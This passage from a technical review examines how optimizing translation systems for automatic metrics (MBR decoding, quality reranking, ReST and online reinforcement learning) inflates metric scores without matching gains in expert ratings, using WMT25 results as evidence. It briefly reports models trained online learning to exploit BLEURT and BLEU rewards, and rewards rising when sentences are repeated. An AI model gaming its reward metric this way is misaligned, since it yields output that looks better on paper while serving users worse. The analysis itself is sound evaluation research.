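The experiment also doesn't isolate the strength of selection, because the temperature changes the pool. A higher temperature makes unusual wording, some of it wrong, more common in the candidates and pseudo-references. The drop in quality may therefore come partly from a worse pool. This is the most natural reading of the Chinese–English result, where the BLEURT score did not rise. From English into German and Chinese, however, BLEURT scored the worse translations 1.0 and 1.7 points higher against a human reference, so the metric misjudged them regardless of the pool's quality. The German–English increase of 0.3 points is too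 small to show much.

### BLEURT could not rank its own choices

The next table shows all six sampling settings for English–Chinese, ordered by MQM score. Top-10 and top-50 are top-k sampling with k set to 10 and 50. Of the metrics shown, MBR decoding used only BLEURT to choose the translations.

| Output | MQM | BLEURT | COMET20 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, τ = 1 | 3.61 | 67.2 | 44.1 | 29.6 |
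| Top-10, τ = 1 | 3.97 | 67.8 | 44.0 | 29.3 |
| Nucleus (90%), τ = 1.5 | 4.09 | 68.6 | 45.6 | 28.2 |
| Top-50, τ = 1 | 4.10 | 68.5 | 45.1 | 28.7 |
| No filter, τ = 1 | 4.12 | 68.5 | 44.9 | 28.4 |
| Epsilon, τ = 2 | 4.40 | 68.9 | 45.1 | 26.6 |
| Beam search | 4.77 | 61.9 | 36.0 | 29.6 |

BLEURT ranked the six MBR outputs in nearly the reverse of the experts' order. In 12 of the 15 pairs, it gave the higher score to the output that the experts rated worse. It matched the experts' order in two pairs, whose MQM scores differed by only 0.01 and 0.03, and tied in one.

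The results for the other language pairs were less extreme. From Chinese into English, BLEURT agreed with the experts in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The counts below combine all four language pairs.

| Metric | MBR output correctly scored above beam search | Agreement on pairs of MBR outputs |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 24 of 24 | 24 of 60 (7 ties) |
| COMET20 | 23 of 24 | 42 of 60 (3 ties) |
| BLEU | 0 of 24 | 48 of 60 |

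BLEURT scores always correctly showed that MBR decoding improved on beam search, but they were no better than chance at identifying the best MBR output. A developer can therefore confirm that optimizing for a metric improves a system, keep tuning with the same metric, and make the translations worse.

BLEU had the opposite problem in that it never scored an MBR output above beam search, but it usually ordered the MBR outputs correctly. This is probably because BLEU falls when wording becomes less predictable, and in this experiment less predictable MBR output usually contained more errors. This does not make BLEU a good measure of translation quality in general, and from German into English its ordering matched the experts' in only 8 of 15 pairs.

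COMET20 did well on both tests overall, but not in every language pair. For English–Chinese, it scored the temperature-2 output higher than the temperature-1 output, as BLEURT did. Many of the differences behind these counts are small, and the 60 pairs are not independent because they reuse the same 24 outputs.

### Larger candidate pools

The 2021 and 2023 studies both measured how BLEURT scores changed as the candidate pool grew. In the 2023 study, lower temperatures worked best with small pools and higher temperatures with large ones. But experts rated only output from the full pools, and Freitag and colleagues left ratings of output from smaller pools to future work. No MQM study has since rated the same method at several pool sizes.

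Tomani and colleagues came closest to testing this. They used MBR decoding with BLEURT on pools of 5, 50 and 1,024 samples from their English–German model, but raters saw only the output from the 50-sample pools. As the pools grew, MetricX scores (here higher is better) rose from 81.1 to 82.5 and then only to 82.9, while COMET22 scores rose from 85.7 to 86.8 and then to 87.0. Ordinary decoding had a COMET22 score of 85.8, slightly above MBR decoding with five samples.

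The quality-prediction method allows an indirect comparison because it shortlisted 50 of 1,024 samples before MBR decoding. It scored 0.9 points better on MetricX and 0.7 better on COMET22 than MBR decoding on 50 ungraded samples from the ordinary model. The experts found no improvement, giving it an error score of 1.45, compared with 1.41 for the ordinary model. The larger pool may not be the reason for the better automatic scores, because the two models were also trained differently.

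The same study examines the effect of combining two optimization methods. In one, called quality prompting, the developer prompts a model trained on metric labels to produce a translation of the highest quality.

| Method | MetricX | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 80.2 | 1.81 |
| Quality prompting | 82.3 | 1.43 |
| MBR with BLEURT, 50 samples | 82.5 | 1.41 |
| Both together | 83.5 | 1.36 |

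MBR decoding alone improved MetricX by 2.3 points and lowered the MQM error score by 0.40. Adding quality prompting improved MetricX by another 1.0 point but lowered the error score by only 0.05, though Tomani and colleagues found this difference statistically significant. The error score again fell less per MetricX point in the second step, by 0.05 MQM points compared with 0.17 in the first.

Tan and colleagues collected human ratings for two pool sizes, using ESA instead of MQM. For all five Qwen models, raters scored the best of 1,024 English–Japanese translations higher than a single sample. Judging by the metrics, much of the improvement came early. For English–Chinese with the 72-billion-parameter model, the MetricX error score fell from 2.53 to 2.27 with the first 8 candidates, and only to 2.14 with all 1,024. On average over six language pairs, BLEU and chrF++ peaked at 16 to 32 candidates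 and then declined slightly, while the neural metrics kept rising. Because no pool sizes between 1 and 1,024 were rated, it is unclear whether people would have preferred the best of 1,024 to the best of 32.

The English–Icelandic translations show how a rare candidate can be chosen when the pool is very large. Tan and colleagues followed one randomly chosen sentence, about the oversight of jails, through larger and larger pools. Higher CometKiwi scores are better.

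| Candidates | CometKiwi score | Selected translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.298 | Garbled Icelandic |
| 16 | 0.357 | Garbled Icelandic with some English |
| 256 | 0.414 | Garbled Icelandic with a long passage in Chinese |
| 1,024 | 0.804 | Chinese, except for the first word |

The Chinese text conveys most of the source's meaning, which is presumably why CometKiwi scored it so highly. The metric is not given the intended language. The score rose gradually up to 256 candidates, then almost doubled when the pool included a fairly good translation into the wrong language. The simple model leaves out large, rare errors of this kind.

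### Repeated rounds of training

No MQM study has rated translations from successive rounds of training with a metric as the reward. The closest evidence comes from *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023), in which people rated translations from 0 (worst) to 6 (best).

ReST alternates between Grow steps and Improve steps. In a Grow step, the model translates each training sentence many times, and a reference-free version of MetricX scores each translation to set its reward. In an Improve step, the model trains on the translations with rewards above a threshold, along with the original training data. Further Improve steps raise the threshold. If a sentence has four translations with rewards of 0.74, 0.83, 0.91 and 0.96, a threshold of 0.7 keeps all of them, 0.8 keeps three and 0.95 keeps one. The next Grow step uses the improved model.

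More steps of either kind generally raised the reward. The table gives results for German–English talks on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |

Human raters scored every version of ReST significantly above the model trained only on human translations, but their ranking of the versions differed from the ranking by reward. Gulcehre and colleagues conclude that a single Grow step was best by human ratings, even though a second raised the reward by another 5.3 points. As with temperature, moderate optimization improved the human ratings, while further optimization raised only the metric.

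Gulcehre and colleagues explain that the more the model changes, the less its translations resemble those on which the reward model learned to predict human judgments. In support of this explanation, a variant penalized for departing from the original model did well in the human ratings, although simply imitating the filtered translations earned higher rewards. The reward model's scores also varied widely for translations that people rated 3 or lower, and repeating a sentence sometimes raised the reward. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest retraining the reward model between Grow steps on human ratings of the latest translations.

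The type of training mattered as well as the amount. A model trained with online reinforcement learning, which updates the model continually as it produces new translations, reached a reward of only 71.6, but its BLEU score fell by nearly 8 points. BLEU did not change under ReST. When the reward was BLEURT or BLEU, the model trained online quickly learned to exploit those metrics. A model can therefore change substantially even when its reward increases only slightly.

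Selection can also add to the effects of training. After three Improve steps, using the training reward to choose the best of 200 translations raised the score to the maximum, above that of the human translations in the data. At that point the metric can no longer distinguish better translations from worse ones. Gulcehre and colleagues report no human ratings of this output.

### Can we convert a metric gain into a human one?

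The organizers of the 2024 WMT metrics competition used that year's systems to estimate how large a metric gain must be before experts notice it. For each pair of systems, they tested whether the MQM scores differed significantly, then fitted a curve that gives the probability of a significant MQM difference for any difference in a metric's score. The table shows the metric differences at which this probability reaches 80%, with BLEURT and COMET22 on a scale of 0 to 100.

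| Metric | English–German | English–Spanish | Japanese–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 5.4 | 11 | 1.4 |
| BLEURT | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| COMET22 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

These differences are much larger than those needed for statistical significance on the metric itself. For English–German, a COMET22 difference of 0.43 points has an 80% chance of being significant on COMET22, but experts need a difference about four times as large to notice it. A significant gain of half a COMET22 point therefore doesn't show that professional translators would notice a change.

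For optimized output, even a gain well above the threshold can be misleading. In the temperature experiment, the English–German BLEURT gains over beam search were 4.2 and 5.2 points, each at least about twice the 2024 threshold. The experts found less than a third as much improvement in the output with the 5.2-point gain as in the output with the 4.2-point gain. MetricX decoding of Gemini's translations improved the MetricX score by 0.93 points, but the experts' ratings did not improve.

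The conversion assumes that a one-point metric gain corresponds to about the same MQM improvement regardless of how a system achieved it. That may be reasonable for ordinary systems, whose developers did not choose each translation by its score, but it was clearly wrong in the 2023 English–German data. The human translation had 0.81 fewer MQM error points than the beam search output and a BLEURT score only 1.7 points higher, a reduction of 0.48 error points per BLEURT point. The reduction per BLEURT point for MBR decoding was 0.076 at a temperature of 1 and 0.019 at a temperature of 2. A conversion based on the human translation would have predicted that the temperature-2 output had about 2.5 fewer error points than the beam search output, which is more than the beam search output had in total.

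The thresholds also estimate only whether a difference would be significant with the number of segments in that competition, not how large it would be. They vary between language pairs, most of all for BLEU. To convert an optimized system's metric gains into gains in expert ratings, a developer would need expert ratings of other outputs optimized in the same way and to a similar degree. The temperature experiment suggests that a modest change in the sampler can invalidate an earlier conversion.

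## Do public evaluations overrate metric-optimized systems?

In WMT's 2025 evaluation, the automatic ranking clearly overrated some metric-optimized systems. Shy-hunyuan-MT, which was trained on metric rewards, ranked first on automatic metrics in 15 of 16 language pairs, but human raters gave it the best score of any machine in only one. The official ranking uses human scores wherever they exist, which corrected most of the overrating. Other optimized systems fell further than Shy-hunyuan-MT when humans scored them, and a few rose.

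### How WMT ranks systems

WMT gets more entries than it can pay people to rate. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation of 60 systems, 36 from participants and 24 that the organizers added. The organizers first ranked them all with a combination of metrics called AutoRank. Raters then judged about 18 systems per language pair. Eight places went to the top-ranked "constrained" systems, which have open weights and at most 20 billion parameters, and the rest went to the highest-ranked remaining systems. Systems that weren't selected for human rating kept their AutoRank position as the official result.

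The human ratings in WMT's general ranking of translation systems are mostly not MQM. In 2024, the ranking used ESA, a cheaper protocol with scores from 0 to 100. In 2025, it used MQM for English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese and ESA for the other 14 pairs. WMT's separate competition for metrics has collected MQM ratings in a few language pairs each year since 2021.

AutoRank usually combines five scores. Three come from the learned metrics MetricX-24, XCOMET-XL and CometKiwi-XL. The other two come from GEMBA-ESA, a method that prompts a large language model to judge a translation without a reference, with GPT-4.1 and Command A as the judges. To put a system's score $x$ on a common scale, the organizers compute

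$$z = \frac{x - \text{median}}{\text{best score} - \text{25th percentile}}$$

for each metric and average the results. They then stretch the averages so that the best system gets 1 and the worst of $N$ systems gets $N$. AutoRank is therefore a score, not a position, and a system with an AutoRank of 4 may be in second place.

When the WMT25 organizers released the automatic results early, they warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that the results might be biased toward systems that use QE reranking or MBR decoding. They had combined several metrics to reduce this bias, but noted that learned metrics correlate with each other and that some teams might have optimized for GEMBA-ESA too.

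### Shy-hunyuan-MT fell in most language pairs

Shy-hunyuan-MT has only 7 billion parameters. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, with rewards from XCOMET-XXL and from GEMBA with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Three of AutoRank's five scores are closely related to these rewards.

The table shows how raters ranked the system. A range such as 2–4 means that the ratings did not clearly separate it from its neighbors. Ranks include the human translation, which existed for every pair except English–Italian. For the two MQM pairs, lower scores are better.

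| Language pair | AutoRank place | Human rank | Its score | Best machine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Korean (MQM) | 1 | 1–3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| English–Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English–Czech | 1 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English–Russian | 1 | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 1 | 2–3 | 91.8 | 92.9 |
| English–Chinese | 1 | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| English–Serbian | 1 | 2–4 | 92.2 | 94.2 |
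| Japanese–Chinese (MQM) | 1 | 3–7 | 6.1 | 4.4 |
| English–Ukrainian | 1 | 4–5 | 88.4 | 90.3 |
| Czech–German | 1 | 4–7 | 87.2 | 90.7 |
| English–Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English–Estonian | 1 | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English–Maasai | 1 | 6 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| English–Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 21 | 19 | 1.7 | 94.9 |

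Some of these drops in rank are weak evidence of overrating. For English–Chinese, Shy-hunyuan-MT trailed the best machine system by only 0.2 points, and the correlation between two annotators' scores was 0.23. A system that a metric ranks first also cannot rise any higher, so even a metric with purely random errors would tend to overrate its top system. But random errors would not repeatedly put the same system first across language pairs.

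The raters still ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT as the best constrained system in ten language pairs, and an additional analysis of 40 Serbian documents found it comparable to GPT-4.1 and the human translation. The annotator found no errors in 15 translations: seven by Gemini 2.5 Pro, five by Shy-hunyuan-MT and three by the human translators. The metrics correctly scored Shy-hunyuan-MT as an unusually good small system, but incorrectly ranked it above Gemini almost everywhere.

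### Learned metrics and language-model judges disagreed

The scores behind AutoRank show which metrics caused the error. The table compares the two systems for English–Japanese. The last column gives Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead after scaling, calculated from the published scores of all 43 systems.

| Metric | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scaled lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XL | 0.592 | 0.550 | +0.25 |
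| CometKiwi-XL | 0.687 | 0.672 | +0.17 |
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 5.5 | 5.7 | +0.10 |
| GEMBA-ESA, Command A | 82.2 | 83.2 | −0.05 |
| GEMBA-ESA, GPT-4.1 | 89.6 | 91.2 | −0.07 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT's average lead over Gemini is 0.08, which gave it an AutoRank of 1.0 and Gemini 2.4. Both judges scored Gemini higher, as did the raters, who gave it 85.8 against 79.9 for Shy-hunyuan-MT. The three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher by enough to outweigh the judges' scores in the average. XCOMET, whose larger version had been used as a reward, contributed the most to the lead.

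This pattern extended beyond Japanese. AutoRank used learned metrics in 14 language pairs. Excluding Japanese–Chinese, XCOMET-XL scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini in all 13 remaining pairs, while the GPT-4.1 judge scored it below Gemini in all 13. The human raters scored Gemini higher in 11 of them. Adding a different kind of judge therefore provided a useful signal, but equal weighting let the related metrics override it. One pair of systems is not enough to conclude that language-model judges are generally harder to exploit, especially once more developers use them as rewards.

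### The MQM results for other optimized systems

Eleven teams reported using MBR decoding, and nine mentioned quality estimation. The next table shows how their entries ranked in the two MQM language pairs. Each cell gives a system's AutoRank place, then its MQM place, among the 18 machine systems that raters judged. Tied systems share the better place.

| System | Selection or reward | English–Korean | Japanese–Chinese |
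|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | Metric rewards | 1 → 1 | 1 → 4 |
| In2x | MBR | – | 2 → 10 |
| Kaze-MT | QE | – | 4 → 9 |
| NTTSU | MBR | – | 9 → 14 |
| CommandA-WMT | MBR | 3 → 7 | 8 → 7 |
| Wenyiil | MBR and QE | 5 → 7 | 6 → 6 |
| Algharb | MBR and QE | 6 → 9 | 5 → 2 |
| Yolu | MBR | 14 → 17 | 14 → 15 |
| Laniqo | MBR and QE | 16 → 18 | 16 → 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None reported | 2 → 2 | 3 → 1 |
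| Claude 4 | None reported | 8 → 4 | 10 → 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None reported | 10 → 5 | 11 → 8 |

The optimized systems lost places in 11 of 15 cases and gained places in two. None of the models the organizers added lost a place in either pair. In2x fell the furthest. AutoRank had ranked it just ahead of Gemini, but its error score of 10.0 was more than twice Gemini's 4.4.

These MQM ratings are also limited because only one annotator judged each translation, and the raters saw documents cut to at most 12 source sentences. Small differences in error score separate several places in the middle of the table. For English–Korean, for example, Wenyiil (4.3) and Algharb (4.4) were not clearly distinguishable from GemTrans in sixth place.

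Systems that used MBR decoding did not always fall in rank, even when they shared a base model. Algharb and Yolu both used MBR decoding and started from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3. Raters judged both in ten language pairs besides Egyptian Arabic and Bhojpuri. Algharb gained places in eight of these and had the highest human score for English–Chinese, while Yolu lost places in all ten. The two teams prepared their data and trained their models differently, and Algharb also used a QE metric, so MBR decoding alone cannot explain either result.

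A second human evaluation supports the contrast for English–Japanese. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators re-rate ten of the WMT25 outputs, including the human translation but not Shy-hunyuan-MT. Their protocol can show several translations of a document side by side, so that an error found in one draws attention to the same error in another. They tested it with one, two, three and four translations on the screen. In all four versions, Gemini and Algharb took the top two places, and Yolu and Laniqo the bottom two. The order in between was less stable. Mistral Medium, which had ranked among the best machines in the official evaluation, came no higher than seventh.

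### The same model with and without optimization

Comparing an entry with the model it was built from removes some of the differences between systems. CommandA-WMT is Command A with added preference tuning, MBR decoding and a reasoning step. Raters judged both in seven language pairs, not counting Maasai, where nearly all translations were unusable.

| Language pair | AutoRank: Command A | AutoRank: CommandA-WMT | Raters: Command A | Raters: CommandA-WMT |
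|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English–Korean (MQM, lower is better) | 6.0 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

AutoRank improved in all seven language pairs. The human score improved in five, although its gains for Italian and Korean were too small to separate the two systems clearly. The Czech–German loss was small but statistically significant. CommandA-WMT therefore fell in the ranking partly because its metric scores overstated a real improvement, not because its changes generally made the translations worse.

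Laniqo is a less favorable case. Its developers tuned EuroLLM-9B and then selected translations with MBR decoding and quality estimation. For English–Italian, Laniqo can be compared with EuroLLM-9B itself and with two other models that received similar scores from the GPT-4.1 judge.

| System | GPT-4.1 judge | XCOMET-XL | MetricX-24 (lower is better) | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laniqo | 75.3 | 0.630 | 4.9 | 53.4 |
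| EuroLLM-9B | 73.5 | 0.509 | 6.8 | 56.6 |
| AyaExpanse-8B | 73.9 | 0.502 | 6.7 | 57.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.7 | 0.494 | 7.1 | 53.6 |

Laniqo had the highest XCOMET-XL score of all 33 systems in this language pair and the lowest human score of the 18 that people rated. It scored above EuroLLM-9B on every metric, but the raters scored EuroLLM-9B higher, even though the organizers had prompted that model with generic instructions that may have put it at a disadvantage. Selection may not be the only cause of Laniqo's low human score, because tuning could also have contributed.

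In this example, the correction by Pombal and colleagues, which predicts an optimized metric's score from other metrics, could work or fail depending on which metrics it uses. The three comparison models have an average XCOMET-XL score of 0.502, so a prediction based on the GPT-4.1 judge would lower Laniqo's score by about 0.13 and put it among systems that raters considered similar. A prediction based on MetricX would lower the score much less, because MetricX also overrated Laniqo. It gave Laniqo a better score than Gemini (4.9 against 5.6, where lower is better), although raters scored Gemini's translations 26 points higher.

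### What else can lower a system's rank

Systems can also do very badly with human raters for reasons other than optimization. In Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect, and the raters gave nine of the 18 machine systems less than 4 points out of 100. The nine included Shy-hunyuan-MT, Algharb, Wenyiil and Yolu, but also AyaExpanse-8B, which the organizers had run without any selection. CometKiwi does not take the intended language or dialect as input. It gave AyaExpanse-8B 0.596 and GPT-4.1 0.534, while the raters gave them 2.0 and 77.0. Training on such a metric might push a model toward the standard language, but the ranking cannot show whether this happened.

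These failures also wasted human ratings, because AutoRank determines which systems people evaluate. Half of the places in the human evaluation for Egyptian Arabic went to systems whose translations the raters considered almost worthless.

In Serbian, UvA-MT dropped from fifth by AutoRank to twelfth among the rated machines because it used the wrong alphabet. The organizers had asked for Cyrillic, but 95.7% of the words in its output were in Latin script. Some raters marked every word as an error for this reason, and Kocmi and colleagues concluded in an additional analysis that these raters might have underrated the translation itself. The system's entry lists only ordinary fine-tuning and no metric-based selection.

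For Bhojpuri and Maasai, AutoRank used only the lexical metric chrF++, because the learned metrics are untested in these languages. It agreed fairly well with the raters on the best Bhojpuri systems. For Maasai, it ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first and Gemini eighth, while the raters preferred Gemini. The Maasai ranking is weak evidence about optimization, because even the human translation scored only 9.6 out of 100.

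Metric bias is most convincing as an explanation when the system used a related metric, the same metric overrates it, and the raters had no separate reason, such as the wrong dialect, to mark it down. Shy-hunyuan-MT in Japanese and Laniqo in Italian come closest to meeting all three conditions. Yolu's consistent falls also suggest metric bias, but the evidence is weaker because the rated systems don't include its base model for comparison.

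### WMT dropped the automatic ranking in 2026

For the conference in Budapest on October 28–29, 2026, the organizers changed the procedure. According to the task description by WMT (2026), they planned to have people rate all main entries except obviously broken ones, and not to publish preliminary results based on metrics. This removes the step in which an inflated metric score could earn a system a place in the human evaluation. The organizers also planned to show raters several translations together, using a sampling method that adapts to the number of systems. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the resulting findings paper with the subtitle *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*.

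Metric optimization can still complicate comparisons between systems. The organizers recommended the previous year's constrained systems, including the Hunyuan model, as starting points and provided a tutorial for tuning Hunyuan. If a team builds on a model trained with metric rewards, its system may retain the effects of that training even if the team doesn't optimize for a metric itself. Sorting entries by whether their developers report MBR decoding or metric rewards would then miss some of the influence of metric optimization.

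The human translations changed as well, because the organizers encouraged translators to edit machine output. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic judge that ranked these post-edited translations first or second in every language pair that had them, with an average rank of 1.3. Translations that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13.3. Editing may have produced better translations, or the judge may favor text that began as machine output. No human scores were available when the judge made this ranking, and the paper leaves the question to the official evaluation.
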